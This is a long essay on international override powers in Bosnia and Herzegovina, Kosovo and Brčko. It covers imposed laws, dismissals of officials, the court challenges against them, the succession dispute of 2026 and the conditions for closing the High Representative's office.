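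The Court reasoned that Petritsch had acted in parliament's place, so the border law was a law of Bosnia and Herzegovina and had to comply with the country's constitution. It reviewed the law and upheld it, but would not review the powers he drew from Annex 10 and the Security Council. Under this approach, which lawyers call "functional duality", one official acts both as an international agent and as a domestic lawmaker, and the Court reviews only the domestic law he makes. A member of parliament can therefore argue that an imposed law is unconstitutional, but cannot ask the Court whether the High Representative needed to impose it.

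In 2010 the Court found electoral rules in the Mostar city statute unconstitutional, six years after Ashdown had imposed them. In its "Ljubić decision" of 2016 it ruled against electoral provisions that Petritsch had added to the Federation's constitution in 2002. The Court was evidently willing to contradict the High Representative, but by then the Federation's provisions had been in force for 14 years.

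In 2004 the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly asked the Venice Commission, the Council's advisory body on constitutional law, whether the High Representative's powers were compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. Ashdown welcomed the inquiry as "very timely" that October in *Speech by the High Representative, Paddy Ashdown, to the Venice Commission*. The Commission examined the whole arrangement in an opinion of March 2005.

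The Commission was sympathetic to the reasons for imposing laws. Németh and Hispán quote it as calling the power "a safety valve" in a system with far too many ways to block legislation. But the Convention's first protocol guarantees elections to the legislature, and this right loses its meaning if somebody else makes the laws. The Commission therefore advised the High Representative to give up the power gradually, while Bosnian politicians reformed the constitution so that parliament could work without him.

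Ending the power therefore depended on the politicians who benefited from the vetoes. They nearly passed a first reform in April 2006, but the package of constitutional amendments fell two votes short of the required two-thirds majority.

### A dismissed official looks for a court

Officials who lost their jobs had less protection than the laws did. On 23 May 2002, four days before he left office, Petritsch suspended Željko Lalić, a judge of the Banja Luka Basic Court. According to OHR's *Removals and Suspensions from Office*, the president of the court had to reassign his cases to other judges without delay. The decision took effect immediately, "without the necessity for any further procedural steps". Some decisions also restricted later employment. In March 2003 Ashdown removed Edhem Bičakčić from his position and barred him from further employment, citing Article V of Annex 10 as his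 authority.

Dragan Kalinić was the speaker of Republika Srpska's parliament and led the Serb Democratic Party, which Radovan Karadžić had founded. In June 2004 Ashdown dismissed him and more than 50 others on one day because Republika Srpska had not helped to arrest war crimes suspects, Karadžić above all. The PIC had been demanding such arrests since before the Bonn conference, but Kalinić had no hearing at which he could answer the complaint. Ashdown made the accusation, judged it and set the penalty, and there was no appeal body above him except the states that had appointed him.

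In its 2005 opinion, the Venice Commission objected to the High Representative's practice of removing officials. Removal can be a severe penalty, and the Commission thought it unacceptable for a political authority to impose it without an independent check or an appeal. It wanted a panel of independent legal experts to approve such decisions until the power ended.

Kalinić and Milorad Bilbija, an intelligence official whom Ashdown had also removed, took their cases to the Constitutional Court. In 2006, in case AP-953/05, the Court found that they lacked the effective legal remedy guaranteed by the European Convention on Human Rights. It made the Bosnian state responsible for protecting their rights, although the state had not dismissed them and could not reinstate them.

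Christian Schwarz-Schilling, a German politician, had by then succeeded Ashdown. On taking office, he had declared that Bosnia and Herzegovina must be fully sovereign and that he must therefore step back. But he responded to the judgment with an order that barred Bosnian institutions from creating a way to review his decisions. The order required courts to reject any case "which challenges or takes issue in any way whatsoever" with a decision of the High Representative, unless he had consented to it first. The government of Republika Srpska quotes these words in BiH Dayton Project's *OHR has destroyed independence, legitimacy of BiH courts*. The government is a party to the dispute and draws the broad conclusion in that title, but its complaint on this point is fair, because the Court had found that removed officials needed a remedy and the High Representative forbade one that would have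 applied to his own decisions.

The last possible place to challenge the High Representative's decisions was the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. A group of officials he had removed in 2004 brought a case there, *Berić and Others v. Bosnia and Herzegovina*, which the Court declared inadmissible in October 2007. The judges held that the Security Council had delegated powers to the High Representative under Chapter VII, so his acts were legally those of the United Nations. The UN is not a party to the European Convention, and Bosnia and Herzegovina was not responsible for what the UN did, so the Court had no jurisdiction.

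This ruling helped supporters of the powers in the dispute over their legal basis, because the Court treated the Council's resolutions as a real delegation of authority, a view Banning rejected seven years later. The same reasoning defeated the removed officials' case, because a stronger link to the Security Council left any European court less able to help them.

Valentin Inzko, High Representative from 2009 to 2021, lifted 58 bans on public employment and political activity in a single decree. BiH Dayton Project's *The High Representative's Punishments by Decree* called the decree a small step because it left other penalties in place. No court had ever decided whether the people affected should have been banned.

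## Bosnia and Herzegovina: what the powers achieved and why they are disputed

Between 1998 and 2005 High Representatives dismissed many officials without a hearing. In the same years Bosnia and Herzegovina acquired a currency, a guarded border, a state court and a single army. High Representatives imposed some of these reforms, and Bosnian politicians negotiated others, knowing that the High Representative might dismiss them or impose his own version if they refused.

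### What the powers produced

| Reform | How it came about |
|---|---|
| Common licence plates | Westendorp's office introduced them in 1998 and set binding deadlines for the changeover |
| Currency | The Dayton constitution provided for a central bank; Westendorp imposed the design of the banknotes in 1998 |
| Property return | The entities passed laws in 1998 under international pressure; Petritsch imposed stronger rules in October 1999 |
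| Border service | The Presidency promised it in November 1999, but parliament did not pass the law; Petritsch imposed it in January 2000 |
| State court | Petritsch imposed the law in November 2000 |
| Single army | Bosnian parliaments passed the laws between 2003 and 2005, under pressure from Ashdown and NATO |
| Single police structure | Ashdown and the European Union pressed for it from 2004; Republika Srpska refused |

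The licence plates cost little and worked almost at once. After the war, a car's plate showed which side's territory it came from, so drivers who crossed the line between the entities risked harassment or worse. The new plates used only letters that look the same in the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets and carried no code for the place of registration. Traffic across the line soon grew. The rule needed little enforcement because most drivers wanted a plate that did not show where they came from.

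The negotiated Dayton constitution had already settled most of the currency arrangements by creating a central bank with a foreign governor and limiting the money it could issue. Westendorp had to impose only the banknote design. Most denominations came in two versions, with different writers' portraits for the Federation and Republika Srpska.

Returning property was much harder, because another family was usually living in the home. Wartime authorities had given abandoned homes to displaced members of their own ethnic group, and local officials did not want to evict them. Petritsch's amendments of October 1999 gave both entities the same rules for evicting these occupants. A month later he dismissed 22 officials in one day, many of them for obstructing returns. By the mid-2000s the housing offices had settled more than 90 per cent of roughly 200,000 claims. Many owners then sold their homes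 and stayed where they were, so the laws were less successful at restoring ethnically mixed towns than at returning property.

The border service took over its first crossing, at Sarajevo airport, in June 2000 and guarded the whole border by the end of 2002. The state court took longer to have a major effect. It gained a war crimes chamber in 2005, and in 2025 the court's judges removed the most powerful politician in Republika Srpska from office.

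Defence reform is the main example of negotiation under threat. In 2002 investigators found that Orao, an aircraft company in Republika Srpska, had been helping Iraq in breach of UN sanctions. Mirko Šarović, the Serb member of the Presidency, resigned the following April before Ashdown could dismiss him. Ashdown then appointed a commission of Bosnian and foreign officials under an American chairman, James Locher. Its first proposals became law in late 2003 and put the entities' armies under a state defence ministry. A second set abolished the entities' defence ministries, and the single army came into being in January 2006.

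The threat may not have been decisive. NATO offered membership of its Partnership for Peace, which most Bosnian leaders wanted, and separate armies were expensive to keep.

### Police reform and the crisis of 2007

Ashdown tried much the same method on the police. In 2004 he appointed a commission under Wilfried Martens, a former Belgian prime minister, to reorganise the country's separate forces. The reward this time was a Stabilisation and Association Agreement with the European Union, an early step towards membership. The EU set three principles: only the state should make laws and budgets for the police, politicians should stay out of police operations, and police districts should follow practical needs, even if some crossed the line between the entities.

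The leaders of Republika Srpska refused to accept the police reform. They were about to lose their army, and the police would be the last armed force under their control. Ashdown could have imposed a police law, but it would have depended on Serb police officers obeying it, and he had no troops of his own to enforce it. NATO had about 60,000 soldiers in the country in early 1996, whereas the EU force that took over in 2004 started with about 7,000 and fell to about 2,500 in 2007. The EU also wanted Bosnian institutions to show that they could adopt a reform themselves. For both reasons, the threat to impose a law was less believable than it had been over the army.

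Miroslav Lajčák, a Slovak diplomat, became High Representative in July 2007 and tried to make the vetoes harder to use. On 19 October he imposed new rules for the Council of Ministers, so that ministers from one people could no longer stop its decisions by staying away. He also told parliament to make similar changes to its procedures by 1 December or he would make them himself. Serb leaders objected that the other two peoples would outvote them. Nikola Špirić, the Serb who chaired the Council of Ministers, resigned on 1 November, and Russia sided with the Serbs.

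The crisis ended in a compromise. Parliament adopted procedural changes that the parties had negotiated, and Lajčák issued an interpretation of his own decision that met the main Serb objections. Party leaders also promised police reform in very general terms, and the EU initialled the agreement on 4 December. The police laws that followed in April 2008 created state agencies to coordinate the police but left the entities' forces in place, which meant that the EU had in effect dropped its principles to end the dispute.

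Lajčák's retreat probably did more lasting damage to the powers than the failure of police reform. A High Representative can impose a rule about absent ministers, but he cannot run a government whose ministers have resigned. Serb leaders had learned that they could make a High Representative bargain by collectively refusing to cooperate, and Lajčák's successor used the powers much less.

### The argument that imposition relieved politicians of responsibility

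The powers had prominent critics well before 2007. Knaus and Martin (2003), in *Travails of the European Raj*, compared the High Representative's office with British rule in India. Both men worked at the European Stability Initiative, a research institute in Berlin and Sarajevo. They object mainly to power without checks. In their account the office first used its powers against specific threats to the peace and ended up using them on weights and measures. Its reasons changed too, from public order to the nationalist parties and then to crime and corruption. (Their count of 54 decisions in 2001 suggests that the Peace Accords Matrix figure for that year is indeed a copying error.)

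Judicial reform is their main example of powers used for convenience. In 2000 the office set up a system that relied on citizens' complaints to find corrupt or biased judges and prosecutors. In the Federation, 572 complaints in 2002 led to 70 investigations. Republika Srpska had about six complaints in the first 18 months. Only six judges and prosecutors in the country lost their jobs. The office then required every judge and prosecutor to resign and reapply, including judges who had received life tenure after passing an earlier review. The Council of Europe objected in an internal document that this would remove tenured judges without proof of misconduct.

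There may have been more misconduct in the courts than the small number of dismissals suggests, because people who distrust the courts may not bother to complain to them. But the new procedure required judges to prove their own fitness, whereas the old one had required the office to prove misconduct.

The essay's argument about responsibility applies to any fallback override power. Suppose electricity prices have to rise to keep the power company solvent. A party that votes for the rise will lose supporters. If the High Representative is going to impose it anyway, every party can vote against it without endangering the electricity supply, and voters have nobody to punish at the next election. Politicians in this position have little reason to compromise.

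Knaus and Martin found parties behaving this way after the election of 11 November 2000, which brought the Alliance for Change, a coalition of non-nationalist parties, to power. International officials had openly favoured the Alliance, but the day after the vote the office imposed ten laws, and it gave incoming officials lists of more to pass within a hundred days. Key parties in the Alliance then said they would form a government only if the office took charge of some of the most controversial social and economic policies. One of them, Haris Silajdžić's Party for Bosnia and Herzegovina, stated in writing that it would join only if the office penalised anyone who obstructed change. In an internal email that November, an official in the office's political department complained that local parties were trying to use it against their opponents.

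Bosnian leaders also complained of taking the blame for decisions that foreigners had made. In October 2001 Zlatko Lagumdžija, who chaired the Council of Ministers, protested that domestic authorities should not answer for the failures of international organisations. In December 2002 Ashdown told the new parliament that the less it reformed, the more he would have to. He meant this as a warning, but a party that wanted a reform without having to vote for it would have taken it more as an offer to impose the reform.

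Politicians now use the argument against the office of the High Representative. When Željka Cvijanović began her second term as the Serb member of the Presidency in November 2026, she said that nobody in Bosnia should keep running from responsibility or waiting for someone else to solve their problems. She blamed imposed decisions for the disorder of the previous four years, according to 24 часа's *Новите членове на Президентството на Босна и Херцеговина встъпиха в длъжност*. She is not a neutral witness, because her party, the Alliance of Independent Social Democrats (SNSD), was in a long confrontation with the High Representative during those years.

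### The reply that deadlock came first

Supporters of the powers answer that politicians were deadlocked before the powers could have made them dependent. Parliament missed the December 1997 deadline for the citizenship law before any High Representative had imposed a law. Knaus and Martin themselves describe wartime leaders doing their best to frustrate the new institutions in those early years.

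Supporters also point to the slowdown in reform after the powers fell into disuse. After Ashdown left in January 2006, High Representatives issued far fewer decisions, and parliament did not take over the work. Most of the large state-building reforms date from before then. OHR's *69th Report of the High Representative for Implementation of the Peace Agreement* (2026) describes considerable progress in building state institutions in the first decades after the war and concludes that "this momentum has come to an end". But the report does not attribute this to the disuse of the powers, and the High Representative who wrote it held those powers.

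The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because other things also changed in 2006. The constitutional reform that might have weakened the vetoes failed. Milorad Dodik, the leader of the SNSD, became prime minister of Republika Srpska and began to talk about a referendum on independence, while Silajdžić campaigned to abolish the entities. Foreign troops were leaving. Any of these could have slowed reform even if High Representatives had kept imposing laws. The powers also remained available, so a party could still refuse to compromise and hope that a High Representative would step in.

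Separating the two accounts would require comparing how the same politicians behave when they expect a law to be imposed and when they don't. Suppose a High Representative had credibly promised never to legislate on food safety but kept the option of doing so on electricity. If dependency was the main problem, the parties should have started to compromise on food safety while still waiting for him to deal with electricity. If deadlock was the main problem, they should have stayed stuck on both. No High Representative made such a promise, but more recent events come closer to a test than the decline after 2006 does.

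In December 2022 the EU offered to open membership talks if Bosnia took eight steps. Parliament then passed several long-delayed reforms "in record time", according to Németh and Nikoloski's September 2024 report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, *Honouring of obligations and commitments by Bosnia and Herzegovina*. The laws covered conflicts of interest, money laundering and the body that appoints judges, and in March 2024 EU leaders agreed to open the talks. This fits neither account well. The vetoes did not stop parliament once its leaders wanted a result, and politicians kept legislating even though the High Representative of the time, Christian Schmidt, was using his powers often.

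In March 2024, Schmidt imposed changes to protect the integrity of elections. Parliament had not passed them, although Németh and Nikoloski found that the parties largely agreed on their substance. Supporters of the powers can argue that even a reform most parties wanted could not get through the system. Knaus and Martin could argue that the parties agreed on the reform but preferred to have someone else enact it.

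From late 2025, international policy put more emphasis on "domestic ownership", meaning leaving room for Bosnian leaders to agree among themselves. The OHR's 69th report found no major breakthroughs by April 2026. This result counts somewhat against the dependency argument, but the trial was short and took place during an election campaign, and Schmidt was still in office.

Internal party documents would be better evidence than any of this. The email of November 2000 is valuable because it records what parties were asking for in private. Similar records from other years could show whether leaders blocked bills that they wanted a High Representative to impose. On the evidence so far, deadlock explains why the powers first seemed necessary, and dependency probably made them harder to give up. The reforms of 2022–2024 suggest that an attractive offer from the EU influenced parliament more than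 either deadlock or dependency did.

### From the genocide-denial law to the conviction of Milorad Dodik

On 23 July 2021, a week before he left office, Valentin Inzko used the powers to amend the criminal code, making it an offence to deny or glorify genocide and war crimes that a court had established. International courts had found that Bosnian Serb forces committed genocide at Srebrenica in 1995, but many Serb politicians denied it and the state parliament had not agreed on a law against denial. Serb politicians responded to the amendment by boycotting the state institutions, and in December the parliament of Republika Srpska voted to begin withdrawing from the state's army, judiciary and tax system. The law gave survivors official recognition of what had happened to them, but it did not settle the dispute over the genocide, and it gave Dodik an issue he could use to rally support.

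The PIC's Steering Board chose Schmidt, a former German minister, as High Representative in May despite Russian objections. In July Russia and China proposed a Security Council resolution to close the office within a year, but only they voted for it, and the other 13 members abstained. Schmidt took over on 1 August. Republika Srpska's leaders argued that he was not High Representative because the Council had not endorsed him.

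Schmidt's most disputed decision concerned the Federation, where few Serbs live. On 2 October 2022, just after the polls closed in the general election, he changed the Federation's constitution and the election law. He enlarged the upper house of the Federation's parliament from 58 to 80 members and set new procedures and deadlines for forming a government. A caretaker government had run the Federation since the 2018 elections, and the "Ljubić decision" had left a gap in the rules for choosing the upper house. The cantonal assemblies that voters had just elected choose the upper house, so Schmidt changed the effect of votes already cast.

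Bosniak and multi-ethnic parties complained that the new rules favoured the largest Croat party, HDZ BiH. Schmidt's defenders replied that the Federation could not go another four years without a new government. But the deadlock had existed for years, so he could have acted well before the vote or after a public debate. In April 2023 he also had to suspend part of the Federation's constitution for a day so that its new government could take office.

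In June 2023 the parliament of Republika Srpska voted for two laws, one to stop applying the decisions of the Constitutional Court and one to stop publishing the High Representative's decisions in its official gazette. On 1 July Schmidt annulled both and added Article 203a to the state's criminal code. The article, as quoted in *Ustavni sud* (Sehercehajic, 2026), makes it a crime for officials, from the state down to local communities, to fail to apply or otherwise respect the High Representative's decisions, or to obstruct them.

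On 7 July, Dodik, by then president of Republika Srpska, signed decrees promulgating the annulled laws. State prosecutors charged him, and in February 2025 the state court sentenced him to a year in prison and banned him from political office for six years. It acquitted Miloš Lukić, the acting director of the official gazette. An appeal panel confirmed the judgment that summer, and on 6 August the Central Election Commission ended Dodik's term as president. The court converted his prison sentence into a fine, according to Avaz's *Usvojena Rezolucija o BiH u Vijeću Evrope*.

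Ashdown had removed elected politicians by decree, whereas Dodik had a trial, a lawyer and an appeal, and was removed by Bosnian officials. His case shows that an outside authority with no police can have its decisions enforced if domestic prosecutors and judges are willing to enforce them. But Schmidt himself had written the law that made it a crime to disobey his decisions, and Dodik broke it six days later.

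After the first verdict, the parliament of Republika Srpska tried to ban the state court and prosecutors from its territory. On 18 October 2025 it annulled the ban and other laws that the Constitutional Court had found unconstitutional, including a separate election law. The conviction may have contributed to this reversal, but the United States lifted its sanctions on Dodik 11 days later, so he may have obtained something in return.

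Dodik has remained influential since losing office. He still leads the SNSD, and the ruling coalition's candidate, Siniša Karan, narrowly won the early election to replace him. Fraud forced a repeat vote at 136 polling stations in February 2026. According to the OHR's 69th report, Dodik talked more openly about secession once he was free of the constraints of office.

Thirty-two members of Republika Srpska's parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down Article 203a. The Court asked the state parliament for its view, and on 13 February 2026 the constitutional committee of the House of Representatives adopted an opinion. According to Lulić's *Šmitova odluka neustavna* (2026), the committee said that the High Representative "has no constitutional competence to enact laws" and that the amendments were therefore unconstitutional. Nenad Stevandić, the speaker of Republika Srpska's parliament,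 called this a verdict on Schmidt with no right of appeal, according to Avaz's *Stevandić*.

The opinion did not bind the Court, which had treated imposed laws as domestic law since 2000. It still mattered politically because it came from a committee of the state parliament, and the High Representative claims to act in the parliament's place.

On 3 July the Court upheld the article. According to Federalna's *Ustavni sud BiH odbio apelaciju SNSD-a* (2026), it found that the offence was accessible, precise and foreseeable enough to satisfy the European Convention's ban on punishment without law, and that the offence protected the rule of law. RTV Slon's *Ustavni sud BiH* points out that the judges ruled only on the article and did not reconsider Dodik's guilt. The Court had no judges chosen by Republika Srpska, because the entity's parliament had refused to fill its seats.

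### A succession that the appointing states could not settle

By then Schmidt had left. He announced on 11 May 2026 that he would step down, which OHR's *Christian Schmidt concludes his mandate as High Representative for Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2026) calls a "personal decision". He had hoped to close the office when he left, but the required reforms were incomplete. The Steering Board met in Sarajevo on 3 and 4 June but could not agree on a successor, according to Xinhua's *International body fails to agree on new BiH High Representative* (2026).

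The United States and Italy proposed Antonio Zanardi Landi, a former Italian diplomat. France and Germany proposed a French diplomat, René Troccaz. Mondo's *Počinje dvodnevno zasjedanje PIC-a u Sarajevu* reports that the Board's European members would not accept Zanardi Landi and that Washington would not support Troccaz. According to Mavrak (2026), in *Upravni odbor PIC-a i dalje bez odluke o novom visokom predstavniku*, the European states believed Troccaz would better represent the EU's interests in Bosnia. Because Italy backed Zanardi Landi, the dispute was not simply between the United States and Europe.

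On 30 June the Board's ambassadors appointed Schmidt's American deputy, Louis Crishock, as acting High Representative from the next day, and gave themselves until 14 July to choose a permanent one. They missed this deadline, as the Bosnian parliament had missed one set by the PIC in 1997, but nobody had the authority to choose for the ambassadors. Federalna's *Ambasadori UO PIC-a* (2026) reported that they agreed instead to keep Crishock on the same terms. The Italian Maurizio Massari and the Dane Peter Sørensen were already under discussion, but the ambassadors did not agree on either.

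Crishock's powers are not entirely clear. According to Čavrag (2026), in *Krišok*, he said in July that he held all the powers of a High Representative, including the Bonn Powers. The Peace Implementation Council's (2026) statement on his appointment is more guarded. If anyone tries to undermine past decisions, he is to take "all necessary measures within his mandate", backed by the Board's "explicit political authority and guidance".

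Adi Ćerimagić of the European Stability Initiative reads this as a restriction. He told European Western Balkans (2026) that Crishock could use executive powers only if someone threatened existing decisions or the Dayton agreement, and only with the explicit political support of the Board's members. The word "only" does not appear in the statement, so Crishock can claim that he has kept all his powers. In practice, an acting official will probably want the support of the body that appointed him before he overrules anyone, if that body is divided.

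If Ćerimagić is right, the appointing states have given themselves the power to check the High Representative, which critics had long wanted someone to have. But these states might have to agree on an emergency measure within days, and they could not agree on a name in six months.

In early December, Republika Srpska's parliament demanded that the foreign judges on the Constitutional Court resign within 30 days, according to RTV Slon's *Crishock*. It also changed the law on its public broadcaster, RTRS, in a way that might have helped the broadcaster escape its debts. Crishock responded at a press conference on 2 December, after a two-day meeting of the Steering Board. He said that only a constitutional amendment could change the Court's composition, and that new laws could not release RTRS from existing obligations. He did not announce any annulments.

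That meeting also ended without a successor. N1's *Acting High Representative Louis Crishock urges Bosnia's leaders to tackle reforms* quotes Crishock as saying that consultations were continuing, that the appointment could be made before the Board's next half-yearly meeting, and that he would stay until its members reached a consensus.

### The conditions for closing the office

The PIC has had a plan for ending the High Representative's mandate since February 2008, when the Steering Board set five objectives and two conditions, known as "5+2". Earlier plans had relied on dates, and the Board had already postponed one closure. Under 5+2 the office closes when Bosnia has met all seven requirements, however long that takes. The OHR's 69th report and Crishock's remarks in December give the position in 2026:

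- **State property.** Bosnian institutions must agree which level of government owns the land and buildings that belonged to the Yugoslav-era state. The OHR reported no progress.
- **Defence property.** They must also settle the ownership of military sites. This depends on much the same dispute.
- **Brčko.** The authorities must carry out the arbitration award that made Brčko a district of its own. The general trend was positive, but Republika Srpska was trying to extend its activities there.
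- **Fiscal sustainability.** The state must have reliable finances. It operated on temporary financing throughout 2025 and again from January 2026, and its budget had stayed at about the same level for more than a decade.
- **Rule of law.** Parliament had not adopted new laws on the state courts or on the body that appoints judges and prosecutors.
- **An agreement with the EU.** Bosnia met this condition when it signed the Stabilisation and Association Agreement in June 2008.
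- **A positive assessment.** The Steering Board must find that the country is fully complying with the Dayton agreement. It has not done so.

State property is the hardest of the objectives. The Constitutional Court has ruled that only the state can pass the necessary law, but Republika Srpska claims the property on its territory and rejects the Court's decisions. In March 2005 Ashdown imposed a temporary ban on selling or transferring state property, to stop the entities from disposing of it before they agreed how to divide it. The ban still blocks investment more than 20 years later, and the OHR says this happens mostly in the Federation. Because the ban protects the state's claim, parties that support the claim can tolerate the deadlock.

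The parties also have reasons not to meet the 5+2 conditions for closing the office. Republika Srpska's leaders want it closed, but they would have to accept state ownership of property to meet the first objective. Many Bosniak politicians regard the office as protection against secession, so they have less reason to hurry. Either side can block closure with the same vetoes that led High Representatives to impose laws.

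The rule-of-law objective has become harder to meet. In 2008 the Board tied it to national strategies on war crimes and judicial reform and a law on foreigners and asylum, and Bosnian institutions adopted all of them that year. By 2026 the OHR was measuring progress by new laws on courts and judicial appointments. Those laws may well be necessary, but the change gives some support to Knaus and Martin's complaint that the mission kept finding new reasons to stay.

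Even if Bosnian politicians met all five objectives, the last condition would leave the decision to the Steering Board. Its members would have to agree that the country was complying with Dayton, and that agreement requires more trust among them than choosing a High Representative does.

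## Kosovo and Brčko: override powers that were wound down

The High Representative's office in Bosnia and Herzegovina remains open despite every plan to close it, but foreign governments wound down similar powers nearby. After four and a half years, they closed an office in Kosovo that could annul laws. In Brčko, a small district in northern Bosnia, an international Supervisor stopped using his powers in 2012 but kept them. Bosnian politicians have since asked him to use them again.

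### The United Nations in Kosovo

Kosovo was a province of Serbia with an ethnic Albanian majority. After NATO's bombing campaign forced Yugoslav troops to leave, the Security Council adopted Resolution 1244 on 10 June 1999, using Chapter VII to place Kosovo under a UN mission. The resolution referred to "basic civilian administrative functions", but the mission's first regulation went much further and gave it all legislative and executive authority, including the administration of the courts. A Special Representative chosen by the UN Secretary-General exercised this authority. *Territorial Administration in the former Yugoslavia* (2001) treats Bosnia and Kosovo as a new departure, because international administrators in both places interpreted their mandates as permission to make law with immediate effect.

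At this stage the mission had no domestic government to override. It even chose which country's laws applied. It first chose the law in force in March 1999, but Albanian judges refused to apply what they saw as Serbian law, and in December 1999 the mission went back to the law in force in 1989.

The second stage began in May 2001, when the Special Representative issued a Constitutional Framework for an elected assembly and a government. Voters chose the assembly that November. The Special Representative reserved several fields for himself, including foreign relations, customs, the appointment of judges and control of the police. The assembly's laws took effect only when he promulgated them, a form of prior approval. If the new institutions acted inconsistently with Resolution 1244 or the Framework, he could take "appropriate measures", and he could dissolve the assembly.

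Michael Steiner, a German diplomat, used this authority on 23 May 2002. Yugoslavia and Macedonia had agreed on their common border the year before, and Kosovo Albanian politicians objected that Belgrade had given away land belonging to Kosovo. The assembly passed a resolution on protecting Kosovo's "territorial integrity". Steiner declared it null and void the same day because borders were outside the assembly's powers, and the Security Council backed him a day later. The annulment had little practical effect, since the resolution had not changed the border, but it showed the assembly that it could not start acting like the parliament of a state.

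Nobody in Kosovo could take Steiner to court, because UN officials had immunity. The human rights panel that the mission later set up could only give advice.

The largest test came on 17 February 2008, when Kosovo's leaders declared independence. Serbia wanted the Special Representative, Joachim Rücker, to annul the declaration, but he did nothing. The International Court of Justice later inferred from his silence that he did not regard the declaration as an act of the assembly under the UN's legal order. A simpler explanation is that he would have lacked the Security Council's united support whichever side he took, because the United States, Britain and France supported independence and Russia opposed it.

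The mission then lost most of its work but kept its legal basis. *States of conflict*, a study by the British research institute IPPR, describes how it shrank from an administration with sweeping powers to a small political mission. Under Resolution 1244 the mission continues unless the Council decides otherwise, so any permanent member can veto its closure. Opinio Juris' *Imagining Gaza, Thinking Kosovo* (2026) credits the UN administration with helping Kosovo to reach stability and statehood, and looks to it for lessons on leaving Gaza. The later resolution on Gaza seems better designed for ending a mission, because the Board of Peace's authority expires at the end of 2027 unless the Council renews it.

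### The International Civilian Representative

Martti Ahtisaari, a UN envoy and former president of Finland, proposed in March 2007 that Kosovo become independent under international supervision, with detailed protections for Serbs and other minorities. Russia would not let the Security Council adopt the Ahtisaari plan, so Kosovo's leaders promised in the declaration of independence to carry it out anyway and invited foreign governments to supervise them. This moved the legal basis for international authority from Chapter VII of the UN Charter to Kosovo's own consent. The 2008 constitution made an International Civilian Representative the final authority on what the plan meant and barred every domestic institution from reviewing or restricting his powers.

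The appointing body was the International Steering Group, made up of states that supported Kosovo's independence. It chose Pieter Feith, a Dutch diplomat, in February 2008. The plan gave him two kinds of power:

- If he judged that the Kosovo authorities had breached the plan, acted against its spirit or seriously undermined the rule of law, he could take corrective measures, such as annulling a law or decision.
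- If officials seriously or repeatedly failed to comply, or seriously obstructed his work, he could sanction them or remove them from office.

Like the High Representative in Bosnia, Feith judged for himself whether a breach had occurred, but the plan gave him a much more detailed standard to apply. For example, it provided for Gračanica to become a municipality with a Serb majority. If the assembly had abolished Gračanica in 2010, Feith could have cited the plan to annul the law. He would have struggled to find grounds for annulling an income tax cut for the rich, such as the one the Allies vetoed in West Germany.

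The plan also required the Steering Group to review his mandate within two years, with the aim of gradually reducing his powers. In ECFR's *« L’indépendance conditionnelle » du Kosovo*, Feith names a "timebound mandate" and local ownership as the lessons of his office, but only the mandate's first review had a deadline. The mandate itself was to end when the Steering Group found that Kosovo had carried out the plan.

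Feith used his corrective powers sparingly. The exact number of his formal decisions is uncertain, but it was far below the hundreds of imposed laws and dismissals in Bosnia. A count would also miss the changes ministers made to drafts after his staff objected.

He had little authority in the north of Kosovo, where Serbs ran the municipalities with money from Belgrade. Serbia never accepted the Ahtisaari plan or cooperated with Feith's office, according to The Independent. In February 2012, more than 99 per cent of voters in a referendum in the north rejected the institutions of the Republic of Kosovo. Serb opinion varied, though. Inter Press Service's *Kosovo to Gain Full Sovereignty* (2012) quotes Oliver Ivanović, Serbia's state secretary for Kosovo, as saying that Kosovo's Serbs had rejected the Steering Group from the start but that any foreign mission was better than none.

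In July 2012 the Steering Group, by then 25 states, found that Kosovo had "substantially implemented" the plan. It could hardly have closed the office without the word "substantially", because the plan's provisions for local government were not working in the north. Kosovo's assembly removed the supervisor from the constitution, and supervision ended on 10 September. Devex's *In Kosovo, international community looks to shift role* quotes Feith as saying that the constitution would "stand alone" from then on.

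Outsiders kept other kinds of influence. Szpala (2012), in *Kosovo (almost) independent*, noted that the EU's rule-of-law mission and NATO's troops were staying and that Kosovo still depended on foreign economic aid. The EU mission's judges and prosecutors continued to handle serious criminal cases until 2018. Outsiders could no longer annul Kosovo's laws, but its government still had to consider how its lenders and protectors would react to them.

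### Why Feith seldom had to overrule anyone

Feith's restraint could mean that the threat of annulment was enough, that Kosovo's government already wanted to do what he asked, or that he had too little support to act.

Kosovo's leaders largely kept the minority protections after the threat was gone. This suggests that the threat was not what had kept the protections in place, but the evidence is not conclusive, because the constitution also protected them. Changing it required the votes of two-thirds of all assembly members and two-thirds of the members from minority communities. A supervisor who never annuls anything can therefore still have a lasting effect by making sure that the right rules enter the constitution during his tenure.

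A fuller explanation is that Kosovo's leaders had agreed to the plan in return for recognition. According to *Kosovo’s Fragile Transition* (2008), a report by the conflict research organisation Crisis Group, 47 states had recognised the country on that basis by September 2008. A government that broke the plan would have risked losing the support of the states it depended on most. Carrying out the plan was also the quickest way to end the supervision. Under the UN, by contrast, the assembly had wanted independence and the mission had not been allowed to grant it. That disagreement led directly to Steiner's annulment in 2002, but it no longer existed by the time Feith arrived.

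The office was also weak. Crisis Group called it "a shell" in September 2008, seven months after independence, and complained that international organisations were undermining the plan they were supposed to help with. Feith was in an awkward position because until 2011 he was also the EU's Special Representative and had to speak for all its members, including the five that did not recognise Kosovo.

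Feith probably made little use of his powers for different reasons in the two parts of Kosovo. In most of the country, he and the government wanted much the same thing, so there was little to annul. In the north, the Serb-run municipalities disagreed with him, but annulling their decisions would have been pointless because their officials did not recognise his authority and he had no police to send. Light use in Kosovo is therefore poor evidence that a fallback power deters a government determined to defy it.

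### How Brčko came under a Supervisor

Brčko was the one territorial question the negotiators at Dayton could not settle. The town lies on the narrow strip of land that joins the two halves of Republika Srpska. Serb forces had captured it during the war and driven out its Bosniaks and Croats, and the Federation wanted it back. The parties agreed to leave the decision to three arbitrators, one from each side and a presiding arbitrator, the American lawyer Robert Owen. If the three could not form a majority, Owen's view would prevail.

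Owen's first award, in February 1997, left the town with Republika Srpska but put it under an international Supervisor. The Federation already held the larger part of the surrounding municipality. A second award a year later required Republika Srpska to prove that it was letting people return and supporting a multi-ethnic local government, but it failed to do so. The Brcko Arbitral Tribunal's *Arbitral Tribunal for Dispute over Inter-Entity Boundary in Brcko Area, Final Award* (1999) records that about 26,000 displaced Serbs were living in Brčko, mostly in other people's homes, and that local officials urged them to stay. One of those officials said that nine had left for the Federation in two years. When a Bosniak shopkeeper moved back with his family, a grenade was thrown into his shop and his car was blown up, but the police arrested nobody.

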